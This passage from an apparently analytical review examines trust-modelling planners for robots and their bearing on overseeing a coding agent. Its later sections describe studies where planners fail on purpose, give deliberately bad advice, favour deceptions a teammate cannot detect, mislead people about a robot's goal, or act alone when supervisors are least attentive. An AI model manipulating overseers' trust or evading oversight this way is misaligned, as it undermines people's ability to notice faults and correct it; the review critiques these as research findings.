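| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 73% | 38% | 15% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 95% | 50% | 8% |

Confidence hardly affects what people do about a bottle, because dropping one carries no penalty. It matters a great deal with the glass, where a person who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of success is equally likely to intervene or not. Oddly, the equation also implies that even someone certain of the robot's success would grab a bottle 27% of the time, more often than they would grab the glass. This happens because people in the model act more erratically when less is at stake.

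The same figures determine how much the robot learns from each of the person's decisions. Suppose the person is equally likely to be trusting, and think the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with any object, or doubtful, and think it has a 50% chance. If they let it take the glass, the probability that they are trusting rises from 50% to 95%. If they let it take a bottle, it rises only to 53%. The robot can therefore build trust safely by moving bottles, but it learns little about how much the person trusts it.

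The planner has to weigh how each choice of object might earn reward now, reveal the person's trust or change it, though only the reward counts directly. Chen and colleagues solved the problem with SARSOP, a program that computes in advance what to do at every belief the robot might hold. They set the discount γ at 0.99, so a delay within the five steps barely reduces a reward's value. SARSOP can handle about 100,000 states, which Chen and colleagues estimate is enough for roughly nine objects on the table. For larger tasks, they suggest planners that search ahead only from the current belief. One of these, DESPOT, has steered a car through a crowd while updating its plan three times a second.

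### Learning the model from people

To estimate the coefficients, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They excluded nine who failed an attention check or left incomplete data, leaving 222. Participants watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and saw the result. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed with high probability. In half the trials the objects came in an order the researchers had picked, such as the glass first or last, and in the other half the order was random.

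Before the task and after every step, participants answered four questions adapted from Bonnie Muir's work on trust in machines. They rated how well they could predict the robot's behaviour, how much they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, was a noisy measurement of θ.

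Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dropped slightly after interventions. People intervened less as their trust rose, most noticeably with the glass, where the intervention rate fell sharply at the highest trust score.

Chen and colleagues tested whether trust improved the predictions by comparing their model with one that assumes each person has a fixed estimate of the robot's chance of success with each object. The log-likelihood was −153.37 for the model with trust and −156.40 for the one without, which means the observed choices were about 21 times as probable under the model with trust.

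The gain of 3.03 points in log-likelihood is weaker support for the model with trust than it sounds. That model fits two coefficients per object where its rival fits one, and extra coefficients nearly always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. A standard correction, the Akaike information criterion, deducts one point of log-likelihood for each coefficient. Three extra coefficients would cancel 3 of the 3.03 points, and counting the noise in the questionnaire as a fourth would put the simpler model ahead. This is a rough check, since the criterion assumes a different method of fitting from the Bayesian one that Chen and colleagues used. They attribute the low likelihood of both models to large differences between users. With so little support from the fit, the argument for the model with trust rests mainly on how the planner performed.

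### Tests with a robot that always succeeded

Chen and colleagues compared two robots. The first followed the trust-POMDP's policy. The second, which they call *myopic*, used the model without trust, so its plan did not account for the effect of its early actions on later interventions. It took the objects in order of reward: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with bottles and left the glass until last. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but neither robot used their answers. Both robots succeeded at everything they tried.

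In the online test, 101 people worked with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one. Another 20 people, ten for each robot, worked with a physical arm, which they could stop by pressing a button.

| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, trust-POMDP against myopic | Higher (p = 0.006) | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Size of the difference in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
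| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

The difference was larger with the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that some online participants were not paying full attention and that a video is a poor substitute for a machine in the same room. But each group had only ten people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Because the robot never failed, every intervention lowered the score by replacing a gain of 1, 2 or 3 points with 0. "Better team performance" in these tests therefore means that people interfered less with a machine that needed no supervision. The result supports the planner as a remedy for undertrust, but it cannot show that the planner keeps people ready to stop a machine that does need supervision, as the overseer of a coding agent must be.

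The tests also don't show how much tracking each person's trust as a hidden variable added to the clear benefit of starting with the bottles. The two robots differed mainly in the order in which they moved the objects, and a designer could write "start with whatever would do least harm" as a fixed rule, without estimating anyone's trust. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that followed such a rule.

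Average trust rose as people watched the robot succeed, but it did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though one group intervened much less. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by a *primacy effect*, a tendency to give a performer more credit for early successes than for late ones. People intervened more often when the myopic robot reached for the glass and the can at the start, and these interventions did not raise trust. But people who let it continue saw it succeed early with a risky object, and their trust rose more. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

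The timing of the robots' moves could also be a simpler explanation for why intervention rates differed even though average trust was equal. The myopic robot reached for the glass at the first step, when trust was lowest, while the trust-POMDP robot reached for it at the fifth, after four chances to succeed. Even if trust had risen identically in both groups, the trust-POMDP robot would have made its riskiest move when trust was higher.

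The primacy effect contradicts the original model, in which a success affects trust in the same way whenever it happens. Chen and colleagues therefore used the real-robot data to fit separate rules for the first two steps and the last three. With these rules, the planner moved the can at the second step instead of the fourth, because an early success with the can raises trust more than a late one. They show a sample run of this policy but report no test with people.

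### Earlier trust inference, and differences between people

The trust-POMDP takes its single trust number, and much of its linear-Gaussian rule, from OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published in 2015. "Online" means that it updates its trust estimate while the person and the robot are working. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the model in full. Participants supervised a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries, and took over the steering with a gamepad when it strayed.

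OPTIMo divides the session into windows of about three seconds. In each window, it predicts a small change in trust from how well the drone is tracking its boundary and whether the tracking has improved or worsened. It then corrects the prediction using what the person did. An intervention counts as evidence of low or falling trust, unless the person had another reason to steer, such as a change of target. OPTIMo can also use direct reports, which participants gave by pressing buttons for trust gained, lost or unchanged.

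Unlike the trust-POMDP, OPTIMo has a separate set of coefficients for each person. Xu trained it on each of 21 participants' first five sessions and tested it on their last five. For one participant whose results Xu reports in detail, it predicted 72% of interventions correctly, and its estimates of reported trust were typically off by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This person's trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second window when the drone performed well, but fell by 0.0118 in the window when it first failed and by 0.0089 in each window when it kept failing. The first failed window therefore cancels the trust gained in almost two good ones.

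OPTIMo estimates trust but does not plan. In later work, Xu had robots respond to a loss of trust by behaving more cautiously. The trust-POMDP goes further by predicting how each possible action will affect trust several steps ahead.

But it uses one set of coefficients for everyone, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 51 people supervising a robot. Most, 59.2%, had "ambivalent" trust dynamics, while 32.6% were pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. A planner fitted to the average would misjudge how the two smaller groups respond to a success or a failure. The study also grouped similar people and fitted one model to each group, which could be a practical compromise for a new overseer with no record to learn from.

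### What the model keeps from Lee and See

The trust-POMDP keeps Lee and See's feedback loop between trust and evidence, and its fitted rules reproduce the trap this loop creates for distrustful people. Someone who always takes the glass never finds out that the robot could have carried it, so their trust stays where it was. Starting with the bottles is a way out, because even a doubtful person has little reason to stop the robot from moving one. Lee and See recommend showing people how the automation has performed, and the planner adds a method for choosing tasks that will produce this evidence.

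But the model simplifies the loop by having trust respond directly to what the robot did, as though people always noticed the result and understood it at once. This is reasonable when a glass either reaches the tray or breaks. But Lee and See expect highly trusting people to monitor less and miss some faults, and the trust-POMDP has no step at which a person could fail to notice one. In the database case, an overseer who approves a bad deletion may see only a message that the command has finished. The model would record a failure and lower its estimate of the overseer's trust, when that trust had probably risen.

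The model includes only performance from Lee and See's three bases of trust. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on how able it seems. Xu likewise asked participants to leave the robot's intentions out of their ratings. This simplification is sensible for a robot arm, but with a coding agent that might ignore a code freeze, an overseer's doubts about whether it will follow instructions may matter more than doubts about its skill.

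Muir's questions do touch on the other bases, since Lee and See associate faith with purpose and dependability with process. Averaging the answers removes these distinctions, which can matter. In one of the pasteurization experiments, the level of performance had most effect on ratings of performance, whereas the presence or absence of a fault had most effect on ratings of process. The trust-POMDP also has no way to include an explanation. If the robot displayed how firmly it was gripping the glass, a viewer might well become more confident, but the model could not represent the change until the glass had moved. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) relaxes this limit slightly by letting trust depend on the message a robot displays after a failed delivery, as well as on the failure itself.

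### What happens to calibration

Lee and See think design should aim for trust that matches capability, whereas the trust-POMDP aims to maximize reward. Chen and colleagues say their policy calibrates trust, and in the tests it did move trust in the right direction. But the robot in those tests never failed, so it warranted as much trust as people could give it, and any policy that raised trust would also have improved calibration. When a robot can fail, the policy that earns the most reward can differ from the one that best calibrates trust.

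Suppose the robot drops the glass 20% of the time. Letting it try is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 points on average, compared with 0 for intervening. A person with perfectly calibrated trust would put its chance of success at 80% and, by the model's equation, let it try 65% of the time, for an average of 0.39 points. A person who wrongly put that chance at 99% would let it try 95% of the time, for an average of 0.57. The planner scores higher when the person overtrusts the robot, because accurate trust is closer to 75%, the level at which letting it try and intervening seem equally good.

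If the robot dropped the glass 30% of the time, the planner would have the opposite incentive. Letting the robot try would lose 0.6 points on average, so the planner would do best with a person who was certain the robot would fail. Maximising reward therefore improves calibration in some conditions and worsens it in others. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations with an unreliable robot, the planner had the robot fail on purpose to lower a person's trust.

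The model has no counterpart to resolution, because the robot's capability is fixed, so there are no different levels for trust to distinguish. A person whose trust barely responded to evidence would have an α near 1 and a β near 0 for every outcome. These values are possible in the model, but it uses the same coefficients for everyone, so it would not distinguish this person from anyone else.

### A single level of trust for every task

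The model retains a little functional specificity, because each object has its own coefficients for converting trust into an expected chance of success. But trust itself is a single number, so moving a bottle safely also raises the person's predicted confidence with the glass. The bottles-first policy depends on people generalising in this way. The same generalisation is dangerous in the database case, where it would extend trust from routine commands to a deletion.

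Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how far people generalise trust from one task to another. They showed 32 people a household robot succeeding or failing at two tasks, then asked how much those people trusted it with those tasks and with others. They ran the same experiment with a simulated self-driving car. On a seven-point scale, trust in the household robot differed by 0.28 points on average between tasks of the same kind, such as picking up two different objects, and by 1.78 between tasks of different kinds, such as picking up an object and crossing a room. Watching the robot do one kind of task also changed how much people trusted it with the other kind, but by less.

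People's trust therefore lies between a single level for everything and a separate level for each task. Soh and colleagues, who include three members of the trust-POMDP team, conclude that a single number is suitable when the tasks are fixed or vary little. For other cases, they replace it with a function that gives a level of trust for any task, using short task descriptions to measure how similar tasks are. One version updates the function by Bayes' rule, another uses a neural network, and a hybrid predicts people's answers better than either. A coding agent with such a model could treat a run of successful installations as strong evidence about how much the overseer trusts it with the next installation, but weak evidence about how much they trust it with a deletion.

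The model handles temporal specificity slightly better, since trust changes after every step. But it cannot represent a robot that becomes less capable halfway through the task, so it also cannot represent a person who fails to notice the decline. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the robot's capability to the state. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) instead splits the person's state into two hidden variables, one for their immediate strategy and one for their slower-changing perception of the robot.

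### When the overseer's behaviour has another cause

Lee and See treat trust as one of several influences on reliance. In the trust-POMDP, trust is the only thing about the person that varies, so the planner must attribute every unexpected decision to trust or to chance. Someone who takes the glass out of confidence in their own hands looks the same to the planner as someone who distrusts the robot. Lee's pasteurization experiments, in which self-confidence mattered as well as trust, suggest that this is common. If the planner responds by moving more bottles, it may be trying to correct distrust that does not exist.

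The opposite mistake, taking inattention for trust, is more serious for an agent that depends on supervision. A person who has stopped watching also doesn't intervene, and when the object is the glass, the model treats this as strong evidence of trust. Chen and colleagues discarded data from people who failed their attention check, which removed some of the inattention before they fitted the model. An agent at work cannot discard its inattentive overseers, so to avoid this mistake it has to include attention in the hidden state, as Akash and colleagues do with workload.

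## Adding workload and choosing how much to show

Akash and colleagues model trust and workload as two hidden states in a POMDP. In each round, the machine chooses how much detail to show the person with its recommendation, a choice the table-clearing robot didn't have. The coding agent could make a similar choice when it asks to delete the rows, showing only the command or including some of the matched records for the overseer to compare. More detail gives the overseer a better chance of catching a mistake, but it takes longer to read, and someone who has already answered forty requests may not read it at all.

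### The reconnaissance task

Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which contained gunmen. Before entering each one, they chose light or heavy armour. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added a 20-second recovery. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, and it missed gunmen as often as it raised false alarms.

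| Level of detail | What the participant saw | A possible counterpart in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whether the robot had detected gunmen, and the armour it recommended | The command and the approval button |
| Medium | The same, plus a bar showing the level of danger on the robot's sensor | The same, plus a score for how closely the rows match |
| High | The same, plus seven thermal images from inside the building | The same, plus a sample of the matched rows |

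Akash and colleagues removed 25 of the 221 people who completed the study, suspecting that they were not engaged because they had taken more than about 40 seconds over at least one response. They fitted the model to the other 196, each of whom played one mission at each level of detail.

In the model, trust and workload are each either high or low. The machine infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation (*compliance*) and workload from how long they take to respond. Both states can change with the type of recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of detail, but the machine controls only the detail. To keep the number of probabilities manageable, the researchers assumed that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that trust and workload do not influence each other.

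In the fitted model, people started with high trust 87% of the time. Their average response took 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. In most situations, high detail was most likely to turn high trust into low trust. The researchers attribute this to people using the images to spot faulty recommendations. People under high workload were more likely to stay there with low detail than with medium detail, perhaps because the bare report left them unsure what to do.

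### Trading accuracy for speed

The planner's reward combines the time that people lose through their choice of armour with the time they take to choose:

*R* = ζ*R*ᴅ + (1 − ζ)*R*ᴛ

*R*ᴅ is the decision reward, *R*ᴛ is the response-time reward, and the designer sets the weight ζ between 0 and 1. With ζ at 0.5, the planner never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the person very probably had high trust and might otherwise follow a bad recommendation.

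Akash and colleagues tested these policies on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions. Fixed high detail produced the best decisions, while fixed low and medium detail produced faster responses. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed high and fixed low detail on both measures. The policy with ζ at 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium detail.

The adaptive display therefore traded accuracy for speed, and the designer could set the balance between them. But a robot that picked a level at random for each building would probably also fall between the two extremes. The researchers compared their policies only with fixed levels, so the results do not show how much estimating trust and workload contributed.

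Another gap is that the scoring makes heavy armour the best choice every time for someone who has only the recommendation to go on. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice adds 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour adds 7. When it recommends heavy armour, following the advice adds 7 seconds, while wearing light armour adds 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 on average. The robot therefore helps only people who use its evidence to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

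The model cannot represent that benefit because its reward equation gives a trusting person the same chance of following a correct recommendation as an incorrect one. The images can therefore improve decisions only by changing the person's trust. An overseer who read the sample of matched rows, approved the good deletions and rejected the bad ones would look like someone whose trust kept switching between high and low.

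### A hidden state that repeats the answer

This happens because the model's trust state is almost the same thing as the person's most recent answer. People with high trust follow the recommendation 97.87% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.71% of the time. If the estimated probability of high trust starts at 50%, one agreement raises it to 99.7% and one disagreement lowers it to 2.1%.

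Such a model can still predict the next answer from the last one and the display. But a designer could get much the same predictions without mentioning trust, by counting how often one agreement follows another at each level of detail. Akash and colleagues cite earlier studies that connect trust to compliance, but they fitted this model to behaviour alone, so the fit does not link its hidden state to the attitude that Lee and See distinguished from reliance.

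Response time is a doubtful guide to workload because people can respond quickly without reading. In the fitted model, a response faster than about 1.19 seconds is more likely to come from someone under low workload. If an overseer quickly clicked "approve" without reading, the model would estimate that their workload was low, and the response-time reward would count the click as a success. The study excluded unusually slow participants but not unusually fast ones.

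Trust and workload may also affect each other. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that people trusted a robot more in high-load tasks than in low-load ones, although the result for self-reported trust was barely significant (p = 0.0494). If this holds for overseers, busy ones, who have less time to check an agent, are also more willing to leave it alone. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the two states may be linked. They also note that they fitted the model to missions with a fixed level of detail, whereas their policies sometimes changed the level rapidly from one building to the next.

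### Planning as if the uncertainty were about to end

To choose a level of detail, the planner uses an approximation called *Q-MDP*. It first calculates Q(*s*, *a*), the best long-run reward for taking action *a* in state *s* if every state were visible. It then averages these values over its belief *b* and picks the action with the highest average:

*a*\* = argmaxₐ Σₛ *b*(*s*) Q(*s*, *a*)

This approximation takes far less computation than an exact solution, but it in effect assumes that the machine will see the true state after its next action, whatever that action is. As a result, it gives no action credit for revealing information about the state.

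The tiger problem shows how Q-MDP can fail. Suppose the agent can also wait, which carries no penalty and provides no information. A Q-MDP agent plans as if it will know where the tiger is after its next action, whether it waits or listens, so it waits to avoid the 1-point penalty for listening. Its belief is still 50% at the next step, so it waits again, and it never opens a door.

The flaw probably did little harm in the reconnaissance game, where a person's answer is equally good evidence of trust at every level of detail. It would matter more for the coding agent, because asking which backup covers the table takes some of the overseer's time and is useful mainly for what the answer reveals about their attention. Q-MDP would count the time but give no value to that information, so the agent would never ask. The solver that Chen and colleagues used for the trust-POMDP plans over beliefs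 and does not have this limitation.

### A driver who can take over

In the reconnaissance game, the person makes every decision and the robot only advises. An agent's overseer is more often like the driver of a self-driving car, who lets the machine act and steps in when something looks wrong. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models this arrangement. A simulated car crosses a town where it may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. At each incident the driver can take over, and is more likely to when their trust is low. Trust is a hidden state with seven levels, and the car can choose only its route.

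Yu and colleagues give this planner a specification to satisfy instead of a reward to maximize. They write it in a formal logic that can express conditions on both the car's position and its belief about the driver. In one specification, the car had to visit three intersections in order without the driver's trust falling below 2. When it reached the last one, the estimated probability that trust was 6 or 7 also had to be at least 50%. The planner searches for the policy most likely to meet the whole specification, and it calculated that this policy would succeed about 84% of the time.

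Twenty-one people then tried the planner's routes and the shortest routes in a driving simulator. The planner's routes met the specification 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5%. Average trust was 4.60 on the planner's routes and 4.39 on the others. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. They also noticed that repeatedly watching the car handle the same kind of incident did not always raise trust, and that drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time found it hard to trust the car again.

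The specification sets a minimum level of trust but no maximum, so a driver who completely trusts a dangerous car would satisfy it. The same logic could express a requirement closer to calibration, such as that trust stay below 4 when the car approaches an incident it handles badly. Yu and colleagues did not test such a requirement.

### A robot that can ask its supervisor

The car in that study cannot ask its driver to take over. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) models a robot that can ask for help, which is closer to an agent's decision to hand back control. The simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through cameras. For each object, the robot either tries to collect it or asks the supervisor to do it with a joystick. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt and take over. The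 team gains 3 points if the robot succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, gains 1 if the robot asks for help, and gains none if the supervisor interrupts. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

The researchers fitted the model to 33 people. With hard objects, supervisors let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. Since supervisors often let the robot continue even when their trust was low, the hidden state is distinct from their behaviour. The researchers also compared the model's estimates with trust ratings they had left out of the fitting. The estimated probability of high trust generally rose with the ratings, although nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10.

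Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. It asks for help with hard ones unless it puts the probability that trust is high above about 73%. Comparing the immediate scores for attempting and asking gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Allowing for interruptions, this falls to 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 points if trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 if it is low. The average of these two values, weighted by the robot's belief about trust, reaches the 1 point for asking when the probability of high trust is 73%. The immediate score therefore explains the policy, without any plan to build trust for later.

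With 18 new participants, the policy had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a policy that ignored trust and never asked for help. The second policy never asked because, averaged over all supervisors, attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 points and asking for help was worth 1. Mangalindan and colleagues did not test a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, which by those estimates would do almost as well as one that never asked. Such a test would help separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of sometimes asking.

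Their planner works over beliefs instead of using Q-MDP, but their published formula for updating those beliefs leaves out some evidence. It counts an interruption as a bad experience that may lower trust, but not as a sign that trust was already low, even though people with low trust interrupt more often. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that trust is high and the supervisor interrupts it at a hard object, the formula lowers the belief to 40%. Bayes' rule, with the same fitted probabilities, would lower it to 17%.

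A more serious problem for oversight is that, with the same hard object, the robot decides whether to ask based on how likely the supervisor is to interrupt. It makes the attempt when the supervisor is unlikely to stop it and asks when they probably would. A coding agent with this policy would run the doubtful deletion if its overseer trusted it, even if that trust was misplaced, and would ask if its overseer was sceptical.

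Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave the supervisor a second task, following a moving ball with a mouse. They estimated the supervisor's trust and engagement in this task on roughly ten-point scales. According to their fitted equation, a supervisor whose trust is 7 lets the robot attempt a hard object 67% of the time at an engagement of 5, and 91% of the time at 9. Under their policy, the robot therefore asks for help with hard objects when engagement is below 5. Above that, the more engaged the supervisor is in the second task, the less trust the robot needs to act alone. In a test with five people, the policy raised the median score from 57 to 65.75 and reduced interruptions from 23 to 16. The policy suits the scoring, but it has the robot act alone most readily when the supervisor is paying it the least attention.

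### New people and new tasks

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* fits a similar two-level model to a third task, in which 16 people either sent a robot to deliver medicine in a hospital or steered it themselves. The results differ widely across the three tasks.

| Study and task | Chance that trust is high at the start | Reliance when trust is high | Reliance when trust is low |
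|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues, armour advice | 87% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Mangalindan and colleagues, hard objects | 82% | 94% | 43% |
| *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, complex deliveries | 6% | 91% | 46% |

The delivery researchers suggest that their participants started with low trust because they were older and had seen the robot fail in practice trials. A planner that took its starting belief from either of the other tasks would have badly misjudged them. Their "high trust" was also overtrust by the game's scoring, because sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, while steering it by hand earned 30.

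Fitting a separate model to each person might avoid some of these errors. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, did this for 16 people in a driving simulator, using trust, workload and perceived risk. Workload helped explain reliance for only one person, possibly because the drivers had no second task. For seven drivers whom the model described well, the researchers fitted it to the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. Predictions of whether the automation was on were correct more than 80% of the time for four drivers, but only 36% of the time in the worst case.

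Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) argue in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* that probabilistic models usually need more data than one driver can supply. Their method instead estimates a range of possible states without giving each one a probability. For 11 of the 20 drivers studied, this range agreed with at least 75% of later self-reports. Some of the ranges were too wide to be very useful. One driver's estimate agreed with every report but covered, on average, 38% of the possible states. The method also failed completely for three drivers who never switched the automation on or off during the fitting period, because their behaviour gave it nothing to learn from. An overseer who approves nearly every request would cause the same problem.

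## Whether an AI may influence the trust it estimates

A planner that predicts how its actions will change a person's trust can also choose actions to cause that change. The table-clearing robot did this harmlessly by moving the bottles first. When its designers simulated a robot that usually drops the glass, the planner chose the odder strategy of failing on purpose.

### Deliberate failure

Chen and colleagues set the robot's chance of dropping the glass at 90%. With the task's usual rewards, an uninterrupted attempt averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, compared with 0 if the person steps in. When the robot could choose only the order of the objects, it reached for the glass first, while trust was lowest and the person was most likely to stop it.

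The researchers then allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stops the robot, their trust is probably low, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it take the can, their trust is probably high, so the robot fails with the bottles on purpose and leaves the glass until last, when the person trusts it so little that they will probably intervene.

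With the smaller reward for bottles, the robot loses at most 0.9 points by failing with all three, so this strategy is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention on the glass by about 12 percentage points (0.9 ÷ 7.8). With the original reward, the robot could lose as much as 3 points, and the chance might have to rise by 38 percentage points. Deliberate failure therefore makes sense when the easy work matters little compared with the accident that failing might prevent. The same reasoning applies when the easy task is installing a package and the accident is losing a database.

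Chen and colleagues compared this policy with one that maximizes trust instead of reward. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each, the reward-maximizing policy averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximizing policy −1.65. They conclude that maximizing trust can harm performance when a robot is unreliable. The reward-maximizing policy was almost certain to score higher, because they scored both policies in the model they had used to find it. They also report no score for a reward-maximizing robot that cannot fail on purpose, so the comparison does not show how much the deliberate failures contributed.

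Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only in simulation, not on people. A person who saw a robot drop three bottles might take over the whole task or stop using the robot.

They describe the policy as calibrating trust, which is only partly right. The person ends up with a more accurate view of the robot's ability to carry the glass but a less accurate view of its ability to carry bottles. A model with a single number for trust cannot represent the error about bottles.

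### Reverse psychology

Someone who distrusts a robot might ignore its advice or do the opposite. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated both responses in a task much like the reconnaissance game. A robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. In both models, trust determines the chance that the person follows the advice. When they don't follow it, the person in the "disuse" model relies on a report received before the mission, while the person in the "reverse psychology" model does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

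If trust is 20% in the second model, a robot trying to get the person to wear the gear should advise against it. The person will then wear it 80% of the time instead of 20%. The robot has as much control when trust is 20% as when it is 80%, and its advice makes no difference at 50%. The planner therefore pushes trust away from 50%. Since a failure changes trust more than a success does in this model, lowering trust is the quickest way to do this, and the robot gives bad advice in order to become distrusted. In runs with accurate sensors that started with trust at 33%, trust ended at 22% on average.

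To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for actions that increase trust. The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. In the same runs, trust now ended at 35%, but the average mission score fell from −768 to −833. The correction also stopped working near the end of the mission, when the robot had little future trust to gain. The same could happen near the end of a session with a coding agent.

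The robot did not manipulate people in the disuse model, so whether it manipulates them depends on how it assumes distrustful people act. The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people, not between people and robots. A wrong assumption also lowered the score. When low-trust people used their own judgement, the average score was −809 if the robot expected reverse psychology and −711 if it expected disuse.

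Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found a similar strategy in a simulation of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and states what they are. The robot, which secretly knows whether the opponent is lying, advises its human teammate whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. If the teammate accuses the opponent, the cards are turned over, showing whether the robot was right. Otherwise, the cards stay hidden and trust does not change.

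The researchers trained one policy to optimize only the team's results and two others to optimize trust as well. The table shows how often each policy successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate.

| What the reward includes | Opponent cheating, so the cards exposed the bad advice | Opponent honest, so the cards stayed hidden | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 | 454 | 12% |
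| Team results and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Team results, and trust only when it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 88% |

Including trust in the reward more than halved the total for the third policy but more than tripled the number of deceptions that the teammate could not discover. Yu and colleagues regard this policy as a good balance between trust and performance. It should concern an overseer, because rewarding an AI for being trusted also rewards it for avoiding detection. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* points to the same danger in data from people, finding that denial was the most effective response for preventing a loss of trust after a failed delivery.

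### Misleading people about the robot's aims

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study people who do not know a robot's goal. Their "trusting" person assumes that the robot acts only to achieve its goal, not to influence anyone. In one example, a person and a robot are setting a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can carry two at a time but brings only one. The trusting person concludes that carrying plates must be hard for the robot and fetches the rest. In one version of the example, this raises the robot's reward from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the person's from 4 to 2. If the person allowed for the robot trying to influence them, they would not be misled, and the robot would carry all the plates.

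Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot helped throughout. The second, which was also designed to get people more involved, began by pushing the pendulum off balance. People took control for more of the time with the second version, but the pendulum spent less time upright. Both versions aimed to keep the pendulum upright, but people's agreement that this was the robot's goal averaged 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the first version and 3.45 for the second. People did not report understanding the second version significantly less well, so they seem not to have noticed that it had given them a false belief about its goal.

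The study was small, and the researchers wrote the robot's opening moves by hand instead of computing them with a planner. It still comes closest of these studies to testing deliberate failure on people. The robot's bad performance did make them take over, but for the wrong reason. Losey and Sadigh suggest that the technique could help in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can slow a patient's recovery. But an overseer who takes over from a coding agent needs to know what is wrong with it.

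### Why this objective is unsafe for oversight

It is reasonable for the robot in the table-clearing task to manage a person's trust because every intervention is worth 0 points and the robot's drop rate for each object is known. But an overseer intervenes because the agent's reliability or aims may differ from what anyone thinks. The planner's model leaves out that possibility, so when it predicts that an action will go well, it counts any intervention as a loss.

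The task's equations show how building trust can increase losses when the robot overestimates its own ability. Suppose the robot puts its chance of dropping the glass at 10%, but the true figure is 40%. It expects an attempt that nobody stops to gain 1.8 points on average, but the attempt would actually lose 1.8. A person who gives it an even chance of success will let it try 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.09 points. If the robot first raises that person's confidence to 95%, they will let it try 92% of the time, for an average loss of 1.65. Raising the person's confidence makes the expected loss about 19 times as large, and the robot does it because it underestimates its chance of dropping the glass.

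In Guo and colleagues' disuse model, too, the level of trust the robot's planner favours depends on whether it assumes the robot's reading of the danger is correct. It normally makes that assumption and favours high trust. When the researchers had it treat the earlier report as correct instead, it favoured low trust, so that people would use their own judgement.

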